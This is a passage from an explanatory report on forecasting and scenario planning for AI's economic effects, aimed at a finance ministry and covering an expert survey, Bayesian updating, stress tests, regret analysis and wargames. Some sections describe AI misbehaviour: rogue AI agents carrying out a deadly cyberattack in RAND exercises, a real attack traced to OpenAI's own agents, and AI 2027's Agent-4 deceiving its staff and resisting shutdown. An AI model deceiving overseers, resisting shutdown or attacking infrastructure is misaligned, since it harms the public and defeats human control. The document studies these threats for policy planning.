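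Only about 3% of the experts the team contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and region, which changed the results little, but they could not correct for an interest in AI strong enough to make someone spend a working day on the questions.

The descriptions have also become dated. When the survey closed in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon was already longer than a working day. The slow case may not have arrived by then, because it requires AI to be as reliable as a person on messier jobs than METR's tasks. But progress in software would have to slow sharply for AI in 2030 to resemble that description.

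### Do the numbers fit together?

A forecaster who is consistent expects, overall, the average of what they expect in each case, weighted by the probabilities. The survey allows a rough check. For annual growth in the five years to 2030, the median economist forecast 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. The weighted average is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5

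and the median economist's direct forecast was also 2.5%. The same calculation for 2050 gives mostly similar results:

| Economists' forecasts for 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of output | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50.1% | 50% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 25% | 44.7% | 62% | 39.5% | 40% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 5% | 8.3% | 15% | 8.0% | 8% |
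| Annual growth in labour productivity | 2% | 3% | 4% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5.6% | 5% |

The unemployment forecasts fit the rule worst, since the direct forecast equals the forecast for slow progress, which has only a 39% chance. This may not be anyone's mistake, because the rule applies to the means of a single forecaster, while the probabilities here are means across forecasters and the forecasts are medians. If three people expect growth of 2%, 2% and 8%, their median is 2% and their mean is 4%, so mixing the two kinds of average can create a mismatch or hide one.

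The survey's design also partly explains the good fit elsewhere. The team looked for probabilities that didn't add up to 100% and for case forecasts that contradicted the overall ones, and invited people to revise them. This changed the group results only slightly, but the table can't show how consistent the economists would have been without help. A ministry should copy the practice, because contradictions are easy to fix while the forecaster can still explain what they meant.

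### What the forecasters disagree about

A ministry could spend a great deal of effort on deciding whether the chance of rapid progress is 10% or 20%. The survey suggests that, for economic forecasts, this matters less than what happens within each case. The argument uses a standard result about variance, a measure of how widely outcomes are spread. If *Y* is economic growth and *S* is the case that comes about, then

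Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

where E means the average. The first term is the average spread of growth within the cases, and the second is the spread between their averages. Karger and colleagues then divided each term in two, separating each forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement between forecasters. For the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the shares are:

| Share of total variance | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
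|---|---|---|
| Within the cases | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between the cases | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that concerns what AI would do to the economy at a given level of capability. Disagreement about which level AI will reach contributes 0.3%.

The method could have traced most of the disagreement to the speed of AI progress. The team illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Most of the gap between their overall growth forecasts comes from the different chances they give rapid progress. The real economists also disagreed about speed, but this made little difference to their growth forecasts because they expected growth to be only 1.3 percentage points higher with rapid progress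 than with slow progress.

This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. But the survey doesn't entirely settle the matter, because two economists who answered for "rapid progress" may have imagined different systems, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, since most people who departed from the descriptions did it in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also accept that the survey may have missed people who expect the fastest progress, and that showing respondents past economic data may have kept forecasts close to historical levels.

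The economists were most uncertain about rapid progress, the case that could change a budget most. Their typical 80% range for annual growth in the late 2040s in that case ran from 1% to 7%. Their median forecasts for rapid progress imply a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, with 45% going to workers, compared with $43.7 trillion and 50% in their overall forecast. Total pay would therefore be about 13% higher with rapid progress, despite workers' smaller share. If the smaller share came without the extra growth, total pay would be 10% lower. A finance ministry therefore can't tell from the probability of rapid progress alone whether to expect more or less tax from wages.

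### Other forecasts and their record

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, and people from AI companies and policy research. In February 2026 the panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the separate survey, but made similar economic forecasts. This fits the finding that economists' growth forecasts depend little on how fast they expect AI to progress.

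Two better-known forecasts give dates, which can't be converted directly into probabilities for the ministry's cases. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. A month earlier, the institute's panel had given a median of 2050, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. The panel gave that assumption an 80% chance, so its forecast implies only a 40% chance by 2050. The two forecasts also use different definitions. The panel required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Metaculus requires a single system that passes a set of tests, including assembling a complicated model car.

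The wording of a question can change the same people's forecasts by decades. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that gave 2047 as the median date by which AI would outperform people at all tasks. When the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the median was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers should have been close. The median date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

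Forecasters have often underestimated progress on tests of AI. In August 2021, paid forecasters recruited for the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best system to score about 13% on a set of difficult mathematics problems by June 2022. The actual score was 50%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

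These errors are a reason to move some probability from the slow case to the faster ones, but probably not much. Organisers tend to ask about tests on which AI is improving quickly, and some forecasts have overestimated progress, as *AI 2027* did for 2025. A forecaster who underestimated mathematics scores may still be right that employers will take decades to adopt AI. Nobody can check the survey's economic forecasts yet, because the earliest are for 2030.

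### Mistakes that stories encourage

People often judge a story to be more likely when details are added to it, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. At a conference in 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although a suspension for any reason must be at least as likely as a suspension following an invasion. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

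People can easily make the same mistake with AI scenarios. They may see little chance that "income tax revenue falls by a tenth by 2030" but find it plausible that "a Chinese company releases a cheap model, British employers replace their clerks, and income tax revenue falls by a tenth by 2030."

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who also co-wrote the 2026 survey, found a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan and estimate how likely the different outcomes were. They tended to raise the probability of each outcome they had imagined without lowering the others enough, so the total exceeded 100%. The most open-minded experts were the most susceptible, although they were usually the better forecasters. This is awkward for scenario planning because it is supposed to make people more open-minded.

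Suppose officials start with 20% for slower progress, 60% for the base case and 20% for faster progress. After spending a day on vivid stories about slower and faster progress, they raise those two estimates to 35% and 45% and leave the base case at 60%, so the total is 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100%, giving 25%, 43% and 32%. But this doesn't remove the effect of the stories. The estimate for faster progress is still 12 points higher than it was a day earlier, without any new evidence.

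It is safer to collect probabilities for the broad classes before anyone reads a story. If the estimates change afterwards, each person should name the fact or argument that changed their mind. Following Morgan and Keith, they can also list several other ways to reach the same outcome, which makes them less likely to judge the whole class by one story. Asking for frequencies also helps. Tversky and Kahneman found that fewer people made the mistake when they counted cases out of 100 instead of giving a percentage. An official could picture 100 possible versions of 2030 and sort them into three piles, which also ensures that the probabilities add up to 100%.

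### Making a first estimate

A ministry can begin with a base rate, meaning how often something similar has happened before. AI has had two widely recognised funding slumps in about 70 years, if the cuts that followed the ALPAC and Lighthill reports count as one. That is a rate of 2/70, or 2.9% a year. The chance of a new slump within four years is then

1 − (1 − 2/70)⁴ = 0.11

or 11%.

This figure is crude. Counting the two early episodes separately raises it to 16%. A new slump also can't begin while an old one is under way. If the slumps lasted 10 and 25 years, only 35 years remain in which one could have started, and the estimate becomes 21%. Even without these adjustments, two events are so few that a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 34%. The calculation also assumes that today's industry, with its large revenues and debts, resembles the small research field of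 1970.

A slump in funding is also different from slow progress, so the ministry needs to connect them. Suppose it puts the chance of a slump at 15%, the chance of slow progress after a slump at 80%, and the chance of slow progress without one at 30%. The overall chance of slow progress is

0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.375

The answer would be about 36% with the lowest of the three base rates, 11%, and about 41% with the highest, 21%. Using a crude base rate therefore changes the answer by only about five percentage points. The 30% figure matters more, so the ministry should spend its time on that.

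It can look at current trends for that figure. In the survey's moderate case, AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, or 40 hours. If "almost all" means 95% and the success curve for the time horizon has a β of 1, the best system would need a 50% horizon of 19 × 40, or 760 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 and doubling every 129 days, it would get there in spring 2028. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would get there in about May 2030, so the software trend could slow by half and still satisfy that part of the moderate case. It is much less certain that robots will satisfy their part. The OECD's specialists expected physical abilities to improve more slowly because training data is scarce and real environments are hard to adapt to.

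Next, the ministry asks several people, including outsiders who don't share its assumptions, for their own estimates. They should work separately so that the most senior person doesn't set the answer. When everyone has written down their reasons, they can discuss the largest differences and revise their numbers privately.

The ministry then has to combine the estimates. If each person's probabilities add up to 100%, the means will too, but the medians may not. The economists' medians in the survey were 38.3%, 50.0% and 10.0%, which add up to 98.3%. Normalising them, by dividing each by 0.983, gives 39%, 51% and 10%. The rapid case gets 10% by this method and 14% by the mean, because a minority of economists gave it a much higher probability than the rest. A ministry worried about extreme outcomes may prefer the mean, which gives that minority some influence. Either way, it should publish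 the spread alongside the average, such as the range of 7% to 20% that the middle half of the economists gave for rapid progress.

### Updating the estimate

When new evidence arrives, the ministry uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities. It multiplies each case's probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that case is true, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the ministry adopts the economists' probabilities and watches for one signal: by the end of 2027, independent tests show an AI system completing almost all five-day software jobs. It puts the chance of this at 10% if AI is on course for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 90% for rapid. These three figures are illustrative.

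| Case | Before | Chance of the signal | Product | After the signal | If the signal doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 0.1 | 0.039 | 10% | 58% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 0.5 | 0.237 | 59% | 40% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 0.9 | 0.126 | 31% | 2% |

The products add up to 0.40, which is the chance the ministry had assigned in advance to seeing the signal. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities. Rapid progress more than doubles, but it remains less likely than moderate progress because its starting probability was so much lower. The last column uses the chances of not seeing the signal, which are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Officials can easily overlook this half of the calculation, because nobody reports that a test result has failed to arrive.

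The result depends on how much the signal's chances differ between the cases. If they were 30%, 50% and 70%, the same event would move the probabilities only to 26%, 53% and 22%. The ministry should therefore write these chances down before the result is known, when nobody is tempted to choose figures that justify a conclusion.

The ministry also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a second coding test gave the same result and the ministry repeated the calculation, the probability of rapid progress would rise to 48%. That would be right only if the second test were independent of the first, given the case. Two coding tests of the same system mostly measure the same ability, so the second should change the estimate very little. Evidence from before March 2026 could also be counted twice, because many of the economists already knew about it when they gave their answers.

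Under Bayes' rule, a case that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A ministry that assigned zero to a plateau or a breakthrough would have to abandon the rule to take that case seriously later. Even a case that everyone considers absurd should start with a percent or two.

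## Testing plans against the cases

A set of cases helps a finance ministry only once officials test a plan against it. The simplest test, which planners call a stress test, needs no probabilities. Officials take one policy, suppose a scenario has come true, and work out what would happen to the policy. They write down where it fails and why, then do the same for the next scenario.

### A retraining course in five futures

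Suppose an employment ministry asks for money to retrain clerks who lose their jobs to AI. Its one-year course would teach them to supervise AI systems and would have 10,000 places a year from 2027 to 2030. The finance ministry can test the course against the five British scenarios. In this table, the middle column comes from the Government Office for Science, and the last column is a judgement about the course.

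| Scenario | What happens to workers | How the course does |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Mostly junior staff lose jobs, and few new roles appear | Graduates outnumber the jobs |
| Open Frontier | Finance, technology and professional firms lay off junior staff and some managers, who often take large pay cuts | A few graduates find well-paid work |
| Augmented Growth | Unemployment is stable, with many new jobs in installing and overseeing AI | It works |
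| Transformation Economy | Sudden losses from 2029. Half the displaced find work, mostly manual, face-to-face or protected by regulation | It is too small and teaches the wrong skills |
| Take-Off | Similar losses, and people approve AI decisions they barely understand | As above, and supervising AI is a formality |

The course works only in Augmented Growth, because it trains everyone for one occupation that grows quickly only in that scenario. The ministry could instead choose the subjects each year based on current vacancies, which in Transformation Economy would probably mean care or construction. That version would do better in at least two more scenarios. Displaced workers would still face low pay in every scenario except Augmented Growth, so the ministry should also consider topping up their wages for a time.

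Timing causes another failure. If 40,000 clerks lose their jobs evenly over four years, everyone gets a place. If they all lose their jobs at the start of 2029, only the 20,000 places for 2029 and 2030 are left, so half the clerks never get one and the places for 2027 and 2028 go unused. A course that could expand quickly would avoid this, but in Transformation Economy it would have to expand just as income-tax revenue fell and welfare costs rose, so the finance ministry would have to set the money aside beforehand.

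### A rule based on computing power

The same test works on regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.

If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 20 months. The rule would then cover many medium-sized companies whose models are far behind the best. If computing power stops growing but methods keep improving, the rule would instead miss increasingly capable models. In the past, the computing power needed for a given result halved every eight months. At that rate, a run just below the threshold would, after two years, match the results of a run that used eight times as much computing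 power at the start.

The rule works even less well if a breakthrough lets developers train strong models with much less computation, as has already happened. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per fragment, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 was the basis for R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best public model.

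The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and designate models that fall below it. The rule can therefore work in all three cases if the Commission notices in time. A government copying the rule should also copy those powers and fund the staff to use them.

### How British departments use their scenarios

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its scenarios to stress-test policies. It also recommends backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, proposes a related test, which is to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better. It argues that many proposals for handling advanced AI fail this test. A determined supporter can nearly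 always invent a story in which the policy succeeds, so an opponent should get a chance to edit it.

The office's most detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It examined each scenario's effects on hospitals, social care, patients, staff and equity, using the same headings so that it could compare the results. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the scenarios were believable and what they had left out.

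The process was careful, but the choice of scenarios weakened the test. All three combine highly capable AI with rapid adoption. A plan that relied on AI to shorten waiting lists would therefore not have been tested against slow adoption by hospitals, which may be the most likely reason for such a plan to fail. The department also left out Open Frontier, where attacks outpace defences and rogue AI systems cause service outages. The published case study is good evidence of how a department can run the exercise, but it names no policy that changed as a result, so it is not good evidence of what the exercise achieves.

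### Measuring regret

If a stress test shows that every plan fails in some case, the ministry needs a way to compare the failures. Suppose it is deciding how to prepare for a fall in revenue from wage taxes. It could wait, prepare in stages by drafting a new tax law now and passing it only if wages start to fall, or prepare fully by moving taxes from wages to profits immediately. Officials score each plan from 0 to 10 in three cases.

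Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best score available in that case. The table gives it in brackets.

| Plan | Plateau | Base | Breakthrough | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 (0) | 5 (2) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| Prepare in stages | 6 (2) | 7 (0) | 6 (3) | 3 |
| Prepare fully | 1 (7) | 6 (1) | 9 (0) | 7 |

A ministry that wants to limit its worst mistake chooses the plan with the lowest maximum regret, which is preparing in stages. That plan is the best of the three only in the base case, but in the other cases it is not much worse than the best plan.

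One flaw in the rule is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change which plan wins. Suppose someone adds a fourth plan, emergency taxes, which scores 0, 0 and 14 on an extended scale. The best score in a breakthrough rises from 9 to 14, so the largest regret from preparing in stages becomes 8. Preparing fully still has a largest regret of 7, so it now wins. A lobbyist could exploit this, so the ministry should settle the list of serious options before anyone calculates regret.

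### When probabilities matter

The ministry can also weight the scores by probability. The economists' averages in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, rounded to 39%, 47% and 14%, can stand in for the three cases, though slow progress in that survey isn't quite a plateau. Waiting then has an expected score of

0.39 × 8 + 0.47 × 5 + 0.14 × 0 = 5.5

Preparing in stages scores 6.5 and preparing fully 4.5, so both methods favour the same plan.

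To see how much the probabilities matter, let *p* be the chance of a breakthrough and split the rest evenly between the other two cases. Preparing in stages scores 6.5 − 0.5*p*, and preparing fully scores 3.5 + 5.5*p*. Full preparation is better only when *p* is above 50%. Most of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%. Preparing in stages scores higher throughout that range, so the ministry has no need to argue about the exact figure.

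The 50% threshold depends on splitting the remaining probability evenly between the plateau and the base case. If a plateau were impossible, full preparation would be the best plan above a 25% chance of a breakthrough, and if the base case were impossible, the threshold would be 62.5%. Waiting is the best plan if the chance of a breakthrough is 14% and the chance of a plateau is above 64%.

Probabilities matter much more if officials can't prepare in stages, perhaps because parliament will vote on tax only once before 2030. Waiting then scores 6.5 − 6.5*p*, and full preparation scores higher once *p* exceeds 25%. Some well-informed forecasters would put *p* above that threshold and others below it. A flexible plan is valuable partly because officials don't have to settle that disagreement.

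But the plan's score of 6 in the breakthrough case depends on the new law taking effect in time. If the law comes too late and the plan scores only 2, its largest regret rises to 7, the same as for full preparation, and the 50% threshold falls to 30%. The ministry would learn more from checking how long tax laws take to pass than from another survey about AI. It also has to decide when to switch plans.

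### Robust decision making

Three cases are few enough to examine by hand, but a plan could fail in a future between them. Robert Lempert, who argued against putting single probabilities on emissions scenarios, worked with Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others at RAND to develop a more thorough test called robust decision making. Analysts simulate a plan in hundreds or thousands of futures and look for the conditions that its failures have in common. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, then simulate it again.

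For example, the ministry's staged plan relies on a £10 billion reserve to cover lost revenue until the new tax starts raising money. Suppose the annual loss grows by £*x* billion each year and the new tax starts raising money after *T* years. The total loss by then is £*xT*²/2 billion, and the plan fails if this exceeds £10 billion. Analysts try every whole number from 1 to 10 for *x* and from 1 to 4 for *T*, which makes 40 futures.

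| Delay (*T*) | The plan fails if *x* is above | Failures in 10 futures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 0 |
| 2 years | 5 | 5 |
| 3 years | 2.2 | 8 |
| 4 years | 1.25 | 9 |

The plan fails in 22 futures. In 16 of them, and in none of the futures where it succeeds, the delay is at least three years and losses grow by at least £3 billion a year. The ministry can now ask whether that combination is believable, without needing to know whether a breakthrough or fast adoption during a plateau would cause it.

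Planners can also use the test to compare remedies. Doubling the reserve cuts the failures from 22 to 14. Taking a year off every delay cuts them to 13, and drafting a law early costs far less than £10 billion. Nobody has claimed that the 40 futures are equally likely, so 22 failures out of 40 does not mean a 55% chance of failure.

RAND used the method with the US Bureau of Reclamation to find which combinations of low flow and long drought would cause water shortages along the Colorado River. Models of a river rest on physical laws and a century of measurements, but AI policy has no accepted model of how capabilities affect wages. Running a bad model a thousand times would make the analysis look thorough without correcting the model's errors. Analysts can partly deal with this by running several rival models and looking for plans that work in all of them.

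Perhaps for this reason, applications to AI policy are hard to find. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to the method and a study that used it to evaluate British state support for nuclear programmes. The nuclear study may be the more useful precedent for a ministry, since it also concerns a government deciding how much to back an expensive technology with an uncertain future.

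### Games with several players

None of these tests includes how others would react to what the ministry does. A tax on AI profits, for example, might lead a developer to move abroad, and another government might offer it a lower rate. Games can test a plan against people who respond to it.

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, players take the roles of governments such as the United States and China and of companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), written after 30 sessions of an early version, describes the hope that the game would reveal plausible futures and important decision points. Facilitators later concluded from 43 games over four years that races to build AI tended to destabilise the game's world, that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those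 of governments. The warnings are sensible, but facilitators help decide what each move leads to, so these conclusions partly reflect what the facilitators already believed.

The AI Futures Project's exercise has the same difficulty. One player acts as the AI and receives goals that may differ from what its makers intended. A participant described one session in which a cautious American government led an international pause and the humans won easily, and another in which China was the cautious power and the AI won easily. The contrast suggests that the success of a pause depends on which country leads it, but another pair of sessions could have gone differently. Another player complained that results depended on the game master's rushed rulings.

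Other groups have adapted the exercise to test their own plans. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a version in which 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement played governments, AI companies, farmers and campaigners over four rounds. Wars and food shortages kept pushing animal welfare aside, and mass protest fared badly when governments cracked down. A campaign that relies on protest could learn from this that it needs another tactic, even if those crises never happen.

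### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run the largest series of simulations. Rich Girven counts 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND now puts its total in the hundreds. Each session lasts two hours. The players usually act as senior American officials advising the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Some players suspected China and wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan, while others suspected a rogue AI and wanted China's help to shut down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so the players looked for actions that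 would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting water and power supplies and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The reasoning is the same as in the regret table, with possible culprits in place of rates of progress.

The week of uncertainty was realistic, since OpenAI took about as long to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

The players' requests depended heavily on the scenario. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* report (2026), which covers ten sessions with 119 participants, an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic, and the players' top priority was better disease surveillance. In Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential* report (2025), China runs a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence and an American company claims to have built it already. Players wanted a credible way to check the company's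 claim. Requests that recur across scenarios are more informative. Players facing either the rogue agents or the rival programmes wanted the government to be able to analyse AI threats quickly and work with AI companies.

A game can show which options people overlook, what information they ask for, and how one side's defensive move looks to another, but not how likely any of this is. Even if players would make a given choice only half the time, they would make it in all four runs one time in 16. The results also depend on who plays. Of the 50 people in the cyberattack games, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, who may take more risks with an imaginary country than a minister would with a real one. Smith and colleagues say that judging which policies are best will take many more runs. Even then, the runs would show what players do in a crisis that RAND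 designed, and a policy that players like could still fail.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

The evidence that scenario planning improves judgement is thinner than its popularity suggests. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reported experiments in which business students gave ranges for uncertain quantities. Working with scenarios generally widened their ranges, which is encouraging because people are usually too sure of their estimates. Schoemaker thought that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because a vivid story makes a neglected outcome seem more likely and so reduces overconfidence. But the same effect misled Tetlock's experts, so a scenario can correct one error by introducing another. A wider range also isn't always better, since a forecast that unemployment will be between 0% and 100% is certain to be correct but useless for planning.

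In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested whether scenario planning reduces a different bias, the framing effect. People often choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss, so "nine in ten clerks keep their jobs" may win more support than "one in ten clerks loses their job". In an experiment with management students, scenario planning reduced the effect and improved decision quality on the study's measure. But a classroom exercise ends before anyone can see how a decision turns out, and students have no careers or departments to protect.

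The usual citation for results in real organisations is *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (2001), by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis. They compared firms in two British industries, water and IT consulting, and found some signs that firms using scenarios did better financially, though the results were mixed. They called the two studies exploratory, and the comparison can't show that scenarios caused the difference.

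Suppose that 100 well-run firms grow by 6% a year and 100 badly run firms by 2%, and that scenario planning has no effect on growth. If 60 of the well-run firms use scenarios but only 20 of the badly run ones do, the firms that use scenarios grow by 5% on average and the rest by 3.3%. A researcher who couldn't measure management quality would credit scenario planning with 1.7 percentage points of growth.

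Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) noted that there have been few experiments on scenario planning. One obstacle is the number of teams required. For example, a government could randomly choose half its policy teams to stress-test their plans, then compare how many plans in each half need emergency changes within three years. If stress-testing cut the share needing such changes from 50% to 30%, a large benefit, researchers would need about 190 teams in total for an 80% chance of detecting it. A single ministry doesn't have that many, though a whole government might.

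For now, a ministry has fair reason to expect that scenarios will make its officials less certain, but weaker reason to expect that they will improve decisions. A stress test that takes a few days is worth trying on that evidence, but justifying the budget for a permanent scenario department would take stronger evidence.

### The Citrini essay

A vivid scenario can also persuade people of more than its evidence supports. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the memo's scenario, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes it, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment has reached 10.2%, prices are falling, and the S&P 500 index of American shares has dropped 38%. The median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected unemployment of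 6% in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly.

Citrini Research presented the essay as a scenario, not a prediction. The day after it was published, the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones by 1.7%. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* blamed the essay, but also mentioned trade uncertainty and pressure from new AI tools. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more careful, suggesting that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal.

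The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the essay with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, and journalists may have exaggerated the essay's effect too. A 1% fall is ordinary for a bad day in the market, and nobody can separate the essay's share of it from the other causes. The essay clearly got traders' attention, but the evidence that it moved prices is weak.

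A finance ministry should still be careful with its own narrative scenarios. If a little-known firm could unsettle some investors with a memo written as if from the future, a government's account of lenders abandoning its bonds could have a larger effect, even with a disclaimer. The ministry could publish the assumptions and results of its stress tests and share the narratives only with the officials who have to work through them.

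## How to identify decision points

The finance ministry's staged plan is to draft a new tax law now and pass it only if wages start to fall. Officials still have to settle how far wages must fall, who will watch them, and how long parliament can wait before the law comes too late. Planners describe all three as questions about decision points, a term that covers different kinds of moment.

A fork is a choice that determines which path events take, such as a developer's decision on whether to let anyone download its best model. A breaking point is a threshold at which a plan stops working, such as the day the ministry's £10 billion reserve runs out. A deadline is the last date on which an option is still open, such as the date of the last vote that could bring the tax law into force before the reserve is empty.

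A candidate decision point must pass three tests. First, the choice must change the outcome. Two paths can look different for a year and end in the same place, so officials should compare the chance of the outcome under each option. Second, someone must have the authority and information to make the choice at the time. Third, the choice must be hard to reverse, because otherwise the ministry can try one option and change its mind.

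Releasing a model for download passes all three tests, since nobody can recall the copies. A crash in AI shares fails the second, because no official chooses it. Hiring a supplier on a three-month contract fails the third. Because a breaking point is not itself a choice, the ministry needs to find the last moment before it when somebody can still change the plan.

### The committee's vote in *AI 2027*

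The story in *AI 2027* splits into two endings when a committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, which its staff suspect of deceiving them. Keeping it leads to human extinction, while slowing down leaves a few people with enormous power.

In the summary by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the better ending needs at least five things to go right besides the vote, even though the endings differ so much that the vote seems to settle everything. The government brings together the country's computing power and leading AI projects. Outside researchers join the safety work. OpenBrain switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. Its staff catch bad behaviour as it emerges. The systems they can now monitor then make breakthroughs in controlling AI, in time to build a superintelligence that obeys.

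If each of these five has an independent 80% chance of working once the committee has voted to slow down, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or 33%. At 50% each, it is 3%. Slowing down would still be the right vote if the alternative were certain extinction, but the vote would be one of several decision points on the way to the good ending.

The way Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the endings also exaggerates the effect of the vote. They built the story one period at a time by asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. They explain in a note that the second ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. The first ending is therefore closer to a forecast than the second, which is closer to a demonstration that a good outcome is possible.

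The committee also probably couldn't enforce its choice. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes that part of the story and gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, each only a month behind. According to a reader's comment, the two assumptions it explores are that Agent-4 resists and that the US government acts competently. With rivals that close, stopping OpenBrain for two months would mostly change which company got there first, so the real choice would belong to whoever could stop all three companies.

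The team has since chosen a different decision point. In its *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway acceleration, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious, reversible steps. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, a team member, argues for spreading development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. A US-China deal would probably change the outcome more than a vote about one company, but both governments would have to agree to it.

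### Forks in the Centre for Future Generations' paired endings

The Centre for Future Generations' endings are useful for practising the tests because some of them depend on events that nobody chooses. In Plateau, the paths split according to the result of one enormous training run. That result matters a great deal, but no company can choose it, so this fork fails the second test.

The same story has a decision point elsewhere. The hackers in the bad ending rely on a downloadable model, so somebody must have released it. That person could have kept it private or tested whether the safeguards were easy to remove, but neither option was left after the release. A government reading Plateau should therefore spend less time predicting the training run and more time deciding who may release the resulting model, and after what tests.

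In the arms race scenario, the rivals either fight or settle into a long standoff. Each side can choose restraint, and war is extremely hard to reverse, but neither side can keep the peace alone. If each independently has a 90% chance of holding back in a crisis, there is an 81% chance that both hold back, and a 35% chance that both do so through five such crises. An earlier decision that makes each crisis less dangerous, such as setting up a hotline, may matter more.

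The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes its scenarios as plausible and as thought-provoking starting points for policy planning. Officials can start from any two endings, list how they differ, and then look for the latest moment at which a named person could have turned one into the other.

### Assumption-Based Planning

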